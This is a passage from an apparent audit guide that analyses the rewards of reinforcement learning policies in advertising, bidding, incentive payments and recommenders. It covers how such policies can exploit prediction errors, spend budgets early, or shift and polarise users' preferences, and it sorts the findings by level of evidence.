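In a live test, the click-through rate rose by 9.71% in the segment of traffic that the policy handled. Yang and colleagues count a rise of 0.5% as substantial. They also tested other rewards on that segment:

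| Reward | Revenue | Click-through rate | Long-click rate | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and user value, weighted by type of campaign | −0.16% | +9.71% | +7.73% | +1.26% |
| Revenue only | +0.23% | −0.74% | −3.81% | −6.29% |
| Revenue and clicks, weighted equally for all campaigns | −1.29% | +11.0% | +11.4% | −1.05% |

The fall in revenue in the first row is not statistically significant. Across the whole platform, revenue rose by 0.27% in the same test, and the engineers don't explain the difference. Some advertisers' budgets may have moved to traffic outside the segment.

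The second row is the most useful to an auditor. Conversions fell by 6.29%, although estimated revenue includes the predicted chance of a conversion whenever an advertiser bids for conversions. The policy may have favoured high bids over likely buyers, or shifted towards other types of campaign. It may also have picked ads whose predicted conversions didn't happen.

The engineers then adjusted the reward for each type of campaign. On campaigns where advertisers pay to have their ads seen, rewarding clicks had raised the click-through rate by 15.87% but cut revenue by 1.43% and the number of ads shown by 2.41%. Switching to a scaled-up revenue term restored revenue and the number of ads shown, but reduced the click-through gain to 0.97%. On conversion campaigns, making conversions the only user-value term turned a 1.09% fall in the conversion rate into a 0.28% rise, but the revenue gain shrank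 from 1.20% to 0.17%.

The policy also tends to set higher reserve prices for users who often convert than for users who often click. Yang and colleagues suggest that this draws more revenue from advertisers who want sales. But the reward counts bids, not the prices advertisers pay, so making the winner pay more doesn't increase it. The reward increases only when the reserve price excludes an ad with lower estimated revenue that would otherwise have won. If Pinterest also uses the reserve as a minimum charge, higher prices are a side effect.

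### Ads that look better than they are

Because this reward comes from predictions, the policy receives too much reward for showing an ad whose predicted value is too high. Ranking makes such ads more likely to win. Suppose ten ads all have a true click rate of 2%, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. On average, the highest of the ten predictions will be about 2.46%, which is 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate. This overestimates the click rate by 23%, even though the predictor is right on average for every ad.

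*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the figure of 1.54 from work by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler. The effect shrinks if some ads really are better than others, or if the errors are positively correlated. For example, a predictor that overestimates all ten ads by the same amount gives none of them an advantage.

*Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) found that a widely used kind of click predictor, in a standard test on real advertising data, overestimated clicks by 3.2% among the top 2% of ads and by 3.9% among the top 10%.

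Pinterest's policy can't directly detect an overestimated ad, because its inputs describe the user and the request. But if the predictor overestimates conversions for one group of users, the policy gets a higher reward by raising the conversion weight for that group, and its reward doesn't fall when the predicted sales don't happen. A reward based on actual clicks and sales would correct the mistake.

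When an ad gets fewer clicks than predicted, an advertiser who pays for each showing may overpay, while the platform may undercharge one who pays per click. In many pay-per-click auctions, the winner pays the lowest price per click that would still have won. If two advertisers each bid $1 and have predicted click rates of 2.4% and 2.1%, the first wins and pays 2.1/2.4 of a dollar, or about 88 cents. If both true rates are 2%, accurate predictions would have made the price $1. *An Analysis of Selection Bias Issue for Online Advertising* (2022) shows that, under certain assumptions, the winner's estimate is inflated more than the runner-up's, which makes prices too low.

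Companies can correct the predictions. Fan and colleagues train the predictor twice and use the disagreement between the two versions to decide how far to shrink every prediction towards the average. In their test, this turned the 3.2% overestimate into an underestimate of 0.4%. It would do less for Pinterest's reward, because rescaling the user-value predictions in each batch largely undoes the shrinking. For example, if predictions of 1%, 3% and 5% shrink to 2%, 3% and 4%, both sets become 0, 0.5 and 1 after rescaling. Only the revenue term, which the engineers don't rescale, would keep the correction.

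Auditors can also check predictions on the ads that survive selection. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examines a Microsoft model that estimates the chance that an ad is relevant to a search. The model's average error was under 2 percentage points on all the ads it scored, but about 8 points on the ads left after filtering, where its estimates were too high. Adjusting the estimates to match the ads that reached the auction cut the error there by 60% to 71%. Microsoft then showed fewer ads, users clicked on them more often, and revenue did not change significantly.

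The correction has to be repeated whenever the winning ads change, including when the correction itself changes them. Somani and colleagues cite earlier work in which adjusting to the winning ads led to a cycle, because each adjustment produced new winners. Pinterest's policy also changes which ads win every time it learns new weights.

Real clicks rose by almost 10% in the live test, which is good evidence that Pinterest's policy does more than exploit prediction errors, but doesn't show that the errors are harmless. Yang and colleagues don't mention the incentive to pick ads whose clicks or conversions are overestimated, or describe any correction for it, so it is unmodeled for now. An auditor could measure it by comparing predicted with actual clicks and conversions, both for the ads the policy chose and for those the ordinary ranking chose.

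### Pinterest's bids and their baseline

Pinterest's bidding system chooses bids for advertisers who give the company a budget. A PID controller adjusts each campaign's bids every few seconds. Once a day, the policy changes how strongly the controller reacts to its present error and to its accumulated error. It can leave each of these two settings unchanged, or raise or lower it by a fixed percentage, such as 20%, which gives nine combinations. Zhou and colleagues kept the range small for safety. They did not let the policy change the controller's third setting because the signal behind it is noisy.

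The system has one reward for the share of the budget spent and another for cost per click. Both measure the change from a baseline, which is the result that the usual settings would have produced:

reward = (result − baseline) / baseline

The reward is based on percentage change from a baseline, which keeps campaigns with expensive clicks from dominating the training. If a click costs $0.98 and the baseline is $1.00, the change is −2%, which counts as an improvement. In offline estimates, this reward cut cost per click by 3.02% before the final day, compared with 2.17% for a reward based on raw values. It also raised final-day revenue by 2.77%, compared with 0.08%.

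Neither reward measures what a click is worth. A policy could lower its cost by buying cheap clicks at times when people seldom go on to buy anything. The published results cover clicks, costs and spending, but not sales. Zhou and colleagues don't discuss this incentive, so it is unmodeled.

The baseline may not be independent of the policy either, because campaigns on the usual settings can compete with campaigns on the learned ones. Suppose campaigns on the learned settings bid more aggressively. Their cost per click rises from $1.00 to $1.02, but they push the cost for campaigns on the usual settings up to $1.05. Comparing the two groups then shows a saving of nearly 3%, although every advertiser pays more per click.

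A single campaign barely affects the market, so training gives little reward for this. The danger is greater when Pinterest compares whole policies in an A/B test or compares the launched policy with a small holdout. Pinterest gives its random trials separate budgets and user groups, which may limit the overlap. But Zhou and colleagues don't state whether the groups are the same for every campaign, or exactly which traffic supplies the baseline. If the groups vary by campaign, campaigns with different settings can still compete in the same auctions.

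### Who gains when a campaign is about to end

The system's shift from low cost to spending the budget begins seven days before a campaign ends. Pinterest measured the results in a seven-day test and for two months after launch:

| Measurement | Spending | Clicks | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day test, all campaigns | Flat | +0.19% | −0.25% |
| Seven-day test, campaigns that ended during it | +0.43% | +0.25% | +0.18% |
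| Two months, seven or more days left | −0.59% | Click-through rate +0.66% | −0.98% |
| Two months, fewer than seven days left | +0.60% | Click-through rate unchanged | −0.72% |

Spending means revenue in the seven-day test and the share of the budget spent in the two-month comparison. The 0.25% fall in cost is statistically significant. The engineers ran no significance test on the two-month figures because the holdout was small, and they treat those figures as indicating only the direction of the change.

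The shift towards spending is a stated aim, and Pinterest benefits because it earns nothing from an unspent budget. An advertiser promoting a concert on Saturday may also want the whole budget spent by then, but another might prefer to keep the remainder if the last clicks are expensive.

The second row suggests that they were. If campaigns would otherwise have spent $100,000 on 100,000 clicks, they spent an extra $430 and got 250 extra clicks, at $1.72 each instead of $1. An advertiser who values a click at $1.50 would have lost money on the extra ones. But the last row, which covers nearly the same phase, suggests the opposite. Advertisers spent 0.60% more at a cost per click 0.72% lower, which bought about 1.3% more clicks, so both sides gained. Noise could explain the difference, so an auditor would need the margins of error for both rows.

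In the seven-day test, cost per click fell by 0.66% for low-budget campaigns and 0.90% for high-budget ones, but by only 0.25% overall. Either some campaigns belong to neither group, or spending moved towards campaigns with expensive clicks.

How the engineers chose the schedule for the shift is clearer evidence of whose interests counted. They compared three versions offline, on campaigns in their last week:

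| Schedule | Revenue | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt switch on the last day | −1.11% | −1.23% |
| Steady shift (chosen) | +0.05% | −0.34% |
| S-shaped shift | +1.41% | +0.49% |

They turned down the version that earned Pinterest the most because it raised advertisers' costs, and the one that saved advertisers the most because it lost revenue. They chose the only version that lowered advertisers' costs without reducing revenue.

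### Meta's bidder plans over several days

Meta's system also bids with advertisers' money, but it optimizes over a longer period. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) started from Meta's existing bidding formula, which has about two dozen adjustable numbers. The researchers added small random changes to its bids on some traffic, logged about 200,000 week-long campaigns, and used a neural network to find better values for those numbers. Meta then deployed the improved formula without the network, so that advertisers could still understand how the system bids.

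The reward is the total value of the auctions a campaign wins, such as the value of the resulting conversions. It doesn't subtract the price of each win, and the budget is a hard limit. The policy therefore gains nothing by leaving money unspent, even when the remaining opportunities are poor. Maximizing value within a budget is a stated aim, but it suits an advertiser only if they want to spend the whole budget.

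The discount factor creates a less obvious incentive to spend early. It is 0.9998 per minute, which gives an effective horizon of 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days. In a week-long campaign, a conversion in the last minute counts for 13% as much as one in the first. Suppose the same money could buy one conversion now or two in six days. The policy would buy the one now, because the two later conversions are together worth only 0.36 of it after discounting.

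Most advertisers would presumably take the two. The engineers chose their settings in a simulator where campaigns lasted one day, so the last minute still counted for 75% as much as the first. They don't discuss what the same discount does over a week. The incentive to spend early is therefore unmodeled, although the simple bidding formula may limit how far the policy can act on it. Spending curves from before and after the change would help show whether it does.

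In two live tests, each a week long and covering about 50 billion ad impressions, a proxy for total value rose by 0.17% and 0.16%. Revenue also rose significantly, but Korenkevych and colleagues don't report by how much. If it rose by more than about 0.17%, advertisers got less value for each dollar. The random bids used to collect data reduced performance by about 0.5% on the traffic involved, over two weeks.

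### Paying people to watch ads

ByteDance, which owns Douyin, has a system that deals with all three parties at once. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a policy that decides how much to offer a user for watching an ad, before the company knows what an advertiser will pay for the slot. Its reward is:

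reward = advertising revenue − λ × payment to the user

The weight λ (lambda) sets how heavily payments count. The company earns revenue once the ad is shown but pays the user only after they watch to the end. If an ad brings in 10 cents and the company offers the user 6 cents, it earns 4 cents from a user who finishes and 10 cents from one who gives up.

The policy can therefore gain by making generous offers to people who tend to quit ads early. Suppose someone finishes only 20% of the ads they start. A 12-cent offer to that person costs 2.4 cents on average, so it can be profitable even though 12 cents exceeds the revenue. Zhao and colleagues explain the payment rule but not this way of gaining from it, so the incentive is unmodeled.

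The policy is meant to account for how one offer affects the next. A session has at most 6 to 20 offers, lasts roughly an hour, and ends as soon as the user turns one down. In a hypothetical example, each ad brings in 10 cents and users who accept always finish the ad. If 30% of users accept an opening offer of 5 cents, the average profit is 1.5 cents. If 50% accept an offer of 8 cents, it is 1 cent. But if accepting also leads to later offers worth 8 cents to the company, the averages become 3.9 and 5 cents, so the higher offer is more profitable.

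Rewards are discounted with a half-life of 15 minutes, so a reward that arrives an hour later counts for about 6% of its value, and one that arrives the next day counts for almost nothing. The engineers note that high payments may lead users to expect more in future. If users still have those expectations when they return the next day, the reward doesn't include the resulting cost.

ByteDance's experiments also provide direct evidence that policies exploit prediction errors. ByteDance trains its policy partly on responses simulated by a model of users, and a penalty lowers the estimated value of actions that look good in the simulation. In an offline evaluation, two versions of the policy with the penalty scored about 21% above the logged profit. Without the penalty, one scored 2.3% below the logged profit and the other 3.5% above it. The scoring program shares many inputs with the user model,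 and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the errors of the two may be related. In a live test, the version that ByteDance launched raised profit per user by 8.0% over the previous policy.

When the company later tested a simpler policy against that version, profit fell by 6.6%. Total payments per user hardly changed, but people saw 23.7% more ads, so the payment per ad shown was about 19% lower. The engineers think the simpler policy spread its offers among many people whose attention advertisers value less. The more profitable policy pays more per ad, probably to people advertisers prefer.

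### What the null result on long-term metrics can show

In four live tests, ByteDance found no significant change in 7-day LT, 30-day LT or users' cumulative lifetime value. Zhao and colleagues don't define LT, which presumably stands for lifetime and reflects how much people keep using the app.

The result is informative about average users because each group had more than 10 million devices. In the first test, 30-day LT rose by 0.0097% (p = 0.147). Judging from these two numbers, a fall of more than about 0.01% is unlikely. If the new way of dividing up the payments had driven away many users within a month, the test should have detected it.

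But ByteDance kept total payments about the same for both groups in each test, because changing the total can itself change LT. The tests therefore don't measure the effect of raising or cutting the total, and every group was offered payments. We can't tell from these tests whether paying people to watch ads is good or bad for them.

The average can also hide harm to a few users. If 1% of users became 1% less active, the average would fall by only 0.01%. LT also doesn't measure whether people stay because they enjoy the app or because they have come to rely on the money. None of these measures covers the advertisers, who pay for the attention of people who may be watching only for the money.

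### Bidders that change each other's market

All these bidding results depend on what rival bidders do. Korenkevych and colleagues treat the other campaigns' bidding policies as part of the environment, like the weather. But the rivals may be using the same system, and when it changes, the prices they all learn from change too. This invented example has two advertisers competing for 100 sales:

| | Advertiser A | Advertiser B |
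|---|---|---|
| Both use the old policy | 50 sales for $500 | 50 sales for $500 |
| Only A uses the new policy | 55 sales for $580 | 45 sales for $470 |
| Both use the new policy | 50 sales for $550 | 50 sales for $550 |

A test before launch shows that the new policy wins more sales than the old one. A test after launch, which puts one advertiser back on the old policy, shows the same advantage. Yet both advertisers now pay 10% more for the same sales as before, and the extra money goes to the platform.

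Meta ran both kinds of test. The second, run after launch with the new policy as the standard, showed almost the same gain as the first. This is good evidence that the advantage lasted after rivals switched, but it can't show that advertisers as a group are better off than before.

Repeated training can keep prices changing. A bidding policy learns from prices that its rivals' old policies helped to set. Once deployed, it changes the prices its rivals retrain on, and their new bids then make its own training data out of date. Bids could settle, climb or cycle, depending on the auction and the budgets.

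Researchers usually simplify how competing bidders adapt to one another. *AuctionNet*, a public simulator, has 48 competing bidders. *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling* (2026) uses it mainly with the other 47 advertisers' bids fixed, but also runs tests in which those advertisers respond. *AIGB-R1* (2026) trains its bidder against opponents already trained with several different methods. Neither set-up matches a market in which every bidder keeps retraining on the others' behaviour.

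A platform that runs the bidding for most of its advertisers could test whether a new bidding policy gives them more for their money or only raises the price of competing. It would divide users into groups with separate budgets, have every campaign in a group use the same policy, and compare results across the groups.

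## Judge whether an incentive becomes behaviour and does harm

Kuaishou's reward favours two short visits over one long one, and ByteDance's reward favours generous offers to people who quit ads early. Neither reward proves that the trained policy acts on these incentives, or that anyone is worse off if it does. An auditor judges behaviour by checking what the policy could have learned and looking for evidence from live systems. Judging harm also requires deciding which of a person's preferences count, since the system may have changed them.

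### What a policy needs to act on an incentive

To learn to act on an incentive, a policy generally needs:

- actions strong enough to change the variable;
- a state that reveals the change;
- training data that cover the change and what followed it;
- a horizon that reaches the payoff.

Without one of these, a policy may still change the variable as a side effect, but it is less likely to have learned to do so for the reward.

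A small set of actions limits a policy's influence only if the options have similar effects. Pinterest's bidding policy can only move two controller settings up or down by a fixed percentage, so it has little power over anything else. Facebook's scheduler has only six options, but choosing the largest instead of the smallest every day for a month could change a habit. An auditor should therefore compare the most extreme options rather than count how many there are.

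Q-learning can miss slow changes if its state is coarse. If a message strengthens a habit but no recorded feature changes, the estimated value of the next state doesn't rise, so the message gets no credit for the habit. YouTube's REINFORCE recommender adds up the rewards that followed each recommendation, so it can credit a recommendation for a change that affects rewards within its window of several hours, even if the state doesn't show the change.

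To predict whether someone will turn off push notifications, Meta uses the number of pushes of that type the person has clicked and the time since they were last active on Facebook. A policy with these two ordinary inputs could detect that someone increasingly relies on notifications to return to the app.

Logs rarely contain long campaigns of influence, so a policy trained on them has few examples to learn from unless its state lets it combine shorter sequences. If an older system chose an action 10% of the time, independently of earlier events, it would choose that action seven times in a row in about one in ten million sequences of seven decisions. Conservative training, such as LinkedIn's, further discourages rare actions.

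A longer horizon gives a system more time to benefit from influencing users, but *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* points out that it also makes the system account for later losses. Clickbait, for example, gets more clicks at first but later makes people distrust the recommendations. A system that optimizes only the next step keeps showing it, while one that plans further ahead has an incentive to stop.

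Retraining on the policy's own data can add examples of actions that were rare in earlier logs. Suppose an older system sent a second message within an hour 1% of the time and the new policy does so 3% of the time. The next log then holds three times as many examples. If they look profitable, the next policy may send a second message 10% of the time, and conservative training no longer holds the action back because it is no longer rare. Sigerson and colleagues note that a bandit trained partly on production data will keep changing even if no engineer works on it.

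Staff can also act on an incentive when the policy can't. One participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop gave the example of a company finding that activity at 7 days predicts activity at 60 days. The company then sends notifications every seven days, which can raise activity at 7 days without raising it at 60.

### Q-learning that polarises simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation in which all four conditions hold. In each episode, a recommender shows one user 30 political posts, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It receives a reward of 1 for each click. Its discount factor is 0.999, so the last click counts for 97% as much as the first. The state records how many posts from each source the user has seen and clicked. The recommender learns by trying actions on the simulated users, so it doesn't depend on logs from an older system.

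The five users start with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Posts from the opposing side polarise left-wing and right-wing users. Each such post multiplies the user's chance of clicking on their own side's posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, but the chance is capped at 75%.

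With left-wing users, the trained policy spent roughly the first quarter of the episode testing their response to left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, which these users seldom click. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing posts, which they were now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist user, whose preferences it could not change, posts that matched their initial tastes. The same phases appeared with users the policy had not been trained on.

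This result depends on how strongly opposing posts polarise people. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one costs 0.3 of an expected click, so it pays only if later clicks make up the loss. Suppose the recommender already knows the user's politics, the factor is fixed and there is no discounting. Its best plan is then to show any right-wing posts first and left-wing posts afterwards:

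| Factor for each opposing post | Best number of right-wing posts | Expected clicks from 30 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0 | 12.0 |
| 1.05 | 12 | 14.1 |
| 1.10 | 7 | 18.0 |

Polarising this user loses clicks if the factor is below about 1.026. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite studies in which exposure to opposing views often made people more partisan, but they add their own simplifying assumption that stronger opinions lead to more clicks. They also assume that users stay for all 30 posts, however much the recommender annoys them.

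A much simpler recommender earned a similar total. It chose the first ten posts at random and then kept to the source with the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because a safer policy was available, yet training repeatedly produced the polarising one. But the simple recommender polarises people too, since ten random posts include about three from the opposing side. A recommender trained with the factor set to 1 would be a cleaner comparison, because it would show what the same training produces when posts can't change anyone.

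### Estimating preference shifts before launch

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way for a company to predict how a new policy would change its users:

1. Train a model on logs of what users saw and chose. The model estimates each user's next preferences, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices.
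2. Use the model to simulate users' choices and preferences under the new policy.
3. Score the items that users choose by their current preferences, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.
4. To reduce unwanted shifts, train the policy on all three scores instead of the first alone.

The test used simulated users whose preferences are represented as directions on a circle. The users start near 130° and tend to adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. Users whose preferences are near 80° or 270° choose less randomly, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. The recommender can choose from only six mixes of content.

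These are the scores when the researchers trained and evaluated policies directly on the simulated users, without the learned model:

| Preferences used for scoring | One-step | Reinforcement learning | One-step, penalised | Reinforcement learning, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

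Planning ahead raised engagement by 31% over the one-step policy, but the items users now chose were worth almost nothing by their initial preferences. The one-step policy shifted preferences in the same direction, though less, so a discount factor of 0 did not prevent the effect. The effect also occurred with only six actions available.

The penalty kept preferences much closer to their starting point, but cut the reinforcement learning policy's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company might disagree. They also judged the penalised policies by the same scores they had used to train them, which gave those policies an advantage.

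The learned model correctly ranked the unpenalised reinforcement learning policy below the penalised one, but it underestimated the damage. It gave the unpenalised policy, which was trained inside the model, a combined score of 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. If a company presents such a forecast, an auditor can use it to compare policies but shouldn't accept a good score as proof that a shift is small.

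Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which a reinforcement learning policy would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ. Users who resist influence would change the result. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), opinions drift most when users consume passively. If users keep cutting their consumption to protect their opinions, those opinions return to where they began, but the users eventually get no benefit from the platform. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the idea to users who influence one another, and identifies conditions under which they would rather adjust their consumption than let their opinions drift.

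### What long experiments on real platforms have found

Platforms rarely publish long experiments. Those that Sigerson and colleagues collected show that people's behaviour can keep changing for months after a change to ranking or notifications:

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook weakened the quality rules in its ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Activity lower after two years |
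| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout group's after three months |
| Pinterest introduced badges | Daily active users up 7% | Still up 2.5% in a test of more than a year |

The Pinterest result supports the assumption LinkedIn's engineers built into their simulator that badges bring people back. The workshop's participants reported that a ranking change can take about a month to reach half of its long-term effect on daily active users. If the remaining gap shrinks by the same fraction each day, a seven-day test captures only about 15% of the long-term effect. These experiments show that platforms can change behaviour, but engineers chose the changes tested, so the results don't show what a policy would learn to do.

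*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides evidence on retraining from a campaign against late-night viewing on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. For about a week in 2022, the platform boosted the ranking of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied to a random 10% of users between 1 and 5 a.m. and ended for each user once one of the videos had appeared. About 18% of users in this group were shown one of the videos, compared with 2% in the control group.

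Night-time use in the boosted group rose by 14.75% during the campaign and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Luo and colleagues conclude that the reminders revealed demand for celebrity content that the recommender had not been meeting. The users' responses became training data, and the recommender then showed them more of the related content. On this account, the campaign produced evidence of this demand that the recommender's usual choices would not have produced.

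The random assignment makes the rise in night-time use convincing, but the explanation is less certain. Over the following eight weeks, the share of games in users' recommendations grew by 3.9%, while that of celebrity entertainment grew by 0.6%. People who stay up later may watch different things at night, and the recommender would learn from that too. In almost every category, users played a larger share of the videos they were offered, which could mean that the recommendations improved or that users' tastes changed. The platform ranks videos by predictions of viewing time, likes, shares and other measures, but Luo and colleagues don't describe the ranker as a reinforcement learning policy.

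*Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) reports an 11-month trial of a learning policy on 8.8 million people who had stopped using a delivery app. The policy chose the content, timing and channel of messages, using a bandit method to explore. A random 10% of people got the app's ordinary messages instead. Marketers supplied and refined the policy's material for four months, then left the policy to run for seven.

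In those seven months, the number of days on which people opened the app from a notification was 57% higher than in the control group. Days with any positive activity were only 2.4% higher, and the difference in days with purchases or similar actions was too small to distinguish from zero. People may have started to wait for notifications before making visits they would have made anyway, but this depends on the share of active days that normally begin with a notification. If that share is 4%, a 57% increase adds about 2.3% to active days, which is nearly all of the 2.4% gain. If it is 20%, the increase adds about 11%, so most of the extra openings must have replaced other visits. Jeunen and colleagues measured engagement, not whether people's tastes had changed.

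Other tests of live systems have the same limitation. One of the corrections to YouTube's REINFORCE recommender nearly tripled its nominations of videos outside the historically top ranks, but Rawat points out that the engineers did not measure whether users' preferences changed. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021) describes how Twitter withheld algorithmically chosen push notifications from a random group of users, but the outcome measured was minutes spent on the platform.

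Academic experiments have tested larger changes. Luo and colleagues cite studies that deactivated people's Facebook accounts or replaced an algorithmic feed with a chronological one, reducing usage and engagement by roughly 20% to 50%. These experiments removed the whole ranking system, so they can't show what a single policy within it has learned.

None of these studies traces a change in users' preferences to a production reinforcement learning policy, as opposed to engagement ranking in general. The tests of learning policies measured clicks, visits and purchases, which can change while preferences stay the same. Because the studies didn't measure preferences separately from behaviour, the lack of a finding is only weak evidence that such policies don't change preferences. An auditor can therefore report preference change as a possible effect of these systems, but not an established one.

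### Whose preferences decide what counts as harm

Proof that a policy changed someone's preferences wouldn't show that it harmed them. For example, a daily reminder might start a habit of language practice that the user comes to value.

Harm is hard to judge because a person may view the influence differently before and after it. Suppose an app sends a reminder every day for 30 days. The user rates each of the first ten at −1 because they are a nuisance, and each of the last 20 at +1 because the habit has become enjoyable. Sending no reminders scores 0, and the user would have kept seeing them as a nuisance.

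Judged by the user's preferences on each day, the reminders score −10 + 20 = 10. Judged by the preferences at the end they score 30, but judged by those at the start they score −30. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count:

| Preferences that count | Send the reminders? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
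| Those the person has at each moment | Yes | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Yes | Ignores earlier objections, so the system gains from any influence that ends in approval |
| Those the person had at the start | No | Can hold people to old wishes after they change their minds |
| Those the person would have developed without the system | No | Gives up on helping people develop better preferences than they would have had anyway |
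| Those at each moment, but only if the system leaves their development unchanged | No | May rule out nearly everything except doing nothing |
| Those at the present step, ignoring the future | No | Still allows influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
| One set that somebody has judged to be correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to make that judgement, and pursuing those preferences can still change them |
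| Every set the person could come to have, with none worse off than if the system did nothing | No | Often permits only doing nothing |

The scores would be the same if the reminders were for a betting game instead of language practice, but many people would judge the two cases differently. The paper's own examples also show that the same influence can seem good or bad depending on the story told about it, even though the mathematics is unchanged. An auditor therefore can't identify harm from the ratings alone.

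A company that sets a reward chooses which of a person's preferences to count, whether or not its engineers discuss the choice. Recommenders trained on clicks and visits mostly use the person's preferences at each moment. A frozen preference model uses the person's initial preferences, and Pinterest's policies with a discount factor of 0 count only the reward from the current step. The penalised policies in Carroll and colleagues' simulation combine the person's current preferences, their initial ones, and those they would have developed under random recommendations.

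Asking users again doesn't fully solve the problem. If a feed has changed someone's interests, a later survey records the new ones, and a system retrained on the answers will serve those new interests. The paper calls this *reward lock-in*.

People may see a product differently after a break from it. Newport's *Top Economists Study What Happens When You Stop Using Facebook* summarises an experiment in which deactivating Facebook freed an average of 60 minutes a day and slightly improved well-being. When the experiment ended, participants said they planned to use Facebook much less. This is evidence that they had been using it more than they would choose to after a break. But the break may also have changed their preferences, so their later view isn't a neutral standard.

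An auditor can make the strongest case for harm when a person's earlier and later preferences agree, as with clickbait that someone disliked beforehand and regrets afterwards. Where they conflict, the auditor should judge the outcome by each and explain which preference the company's reward follows. The sleep-reminder campaign failed at the platform's stated aim of reducing unhealthy late-night use, but usage data can't show whether the people who stayed up later were glad they did.

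## Separate what documents prove from what needs data or experiments

Some conclusions in an audit can be much better supported than others. Facebook's engineers wrote that their controller tracks total volume, so that needs no test. The claim that Kuaishou's policy breaks up people's visits is inferred from arithmetic on a reward formula, and no published result shows it happening. The auditor's last step is to label each finding with its supporting evidence and what is still missing.

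### Four levels of evidence

1. *Shown*: a passage in the documents establishes the finding without further assumptions.
2. *Implied*: the finding follows from the documents once the auditor adds assumptions, which the auditor lists.
3. *Needs records*: logs or access to the trained model could settle it.
4. *Needs an experiment*: only a random comparison between people, campaigns or auctions could settle it.

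Kuaishou's engineers state that their retention system minimises the discounted time between sessions, so the documents show its objective. With a gamma of 0.95 and the visiting patterns in the worked example, that objective implies an incentive to split one visit into two. An auditor would need records to learn whether the trained policy ranks videos differently for people who might split their visits, and an experiment to learn whether the policy causes them to split their visits.

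The table places one finding from each product area on the scale.

| Area | Finding | Level | Evidence that would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification frequency (Facebook) | The volume target doesn't limit what one person receives | Shown | A list of individual caps, to learn whether anything else does |
| Sending decisions (Douyin) | The policy gains by preventing a day off | Implied, if the period ends at midnight and no rule limits night messages | The period's end time and the full set of rules |
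| Advertising (Pinterest) | The policy favours ads whose clicks the predictor overestimates | Needs records | Predicted and actual clicks for the ads it chose |
| Feeds (Kuaishou) | The policy makes visits shorter and more frequent | Needs an experiment | Session counts and lengths for both groups in the 100-day live test |

The last row doesn't require a new experiment. Kuaishou has already run the test and published only some of the results, so an auditor should ask for old test results before proposing new tests.

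### Tests on logs and trained models

The easiest test compares predicted rewards with outcomes. For Pinterest, the auditor compares the average predicted click rate of the ads the policy chose with their actual click rate. If the actual rate is 2%, about 75,000 impressions give a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points, enough to reveal a 10% overestimate. If one impression in 2,000 leads to a sale, measuring the sales rate with the same relative precision takes about three million impressions.

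This test affects no users, but an average can hide errors that cancel out. If the predictor is 10% too high for half of users and 10% too low for the rest, the total looks right while the policy exploits the first half. The auditor should therefore split the results by the features the policy receives. The test also can't distinguish a wanted click from an accidental one.

An auditor with a copy of the model can also compare its Q-values for two users who differ only in the share of their visits that begin with a notification. Suppose that share is 10% for the first user and 60% for the second, and their highest Q-values are 8.0 and 8.6. If the auditor estimates from logs of random actions that a message has a 2% chance of moving a user from the first state to the second, and gamma is 0.9, then the Q-values imply that this effect is worth 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.6 ≈ 0.011 per message. That would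 outweigh a penalty of 0.005 per message, so the policy would have a learned incentive to make people rely on notifications.

The probe takes little computing time, but changing one feature alone can create an impossible user, such as one who starts most visits from notifications yet hasn't tapped one for a month. The model has no data on such people, so its output for them can be meaningless. The auditor should change related features together or compare matched pairs of real users. The probe also misses anything the state leaves out, such as opinions. YouTube's REINFORCE recommender and LinkedIn's 2025 system don't choose by Q-values, so for those systems the auditor can only compare action probabilities.

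The company can find out what planning ahead contributes by training the same policy on the same logs with different discount factors. Where a version with a discount factor of 0 makes a different decision from the production version, that decision depends on later rewards. In the two-state example for Facebook's scheduler, the two versions would differ on whether to notify an inactive user.

Training is noisy, so the company needs to train several copies of each version, which multiplies the computing required. It should also hold total volume equal across versions, because otherwise any difference may only be due to one version sending more. Even then, the test misses any slow effects that the company selects for in its A/B tests.

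### Tests on people

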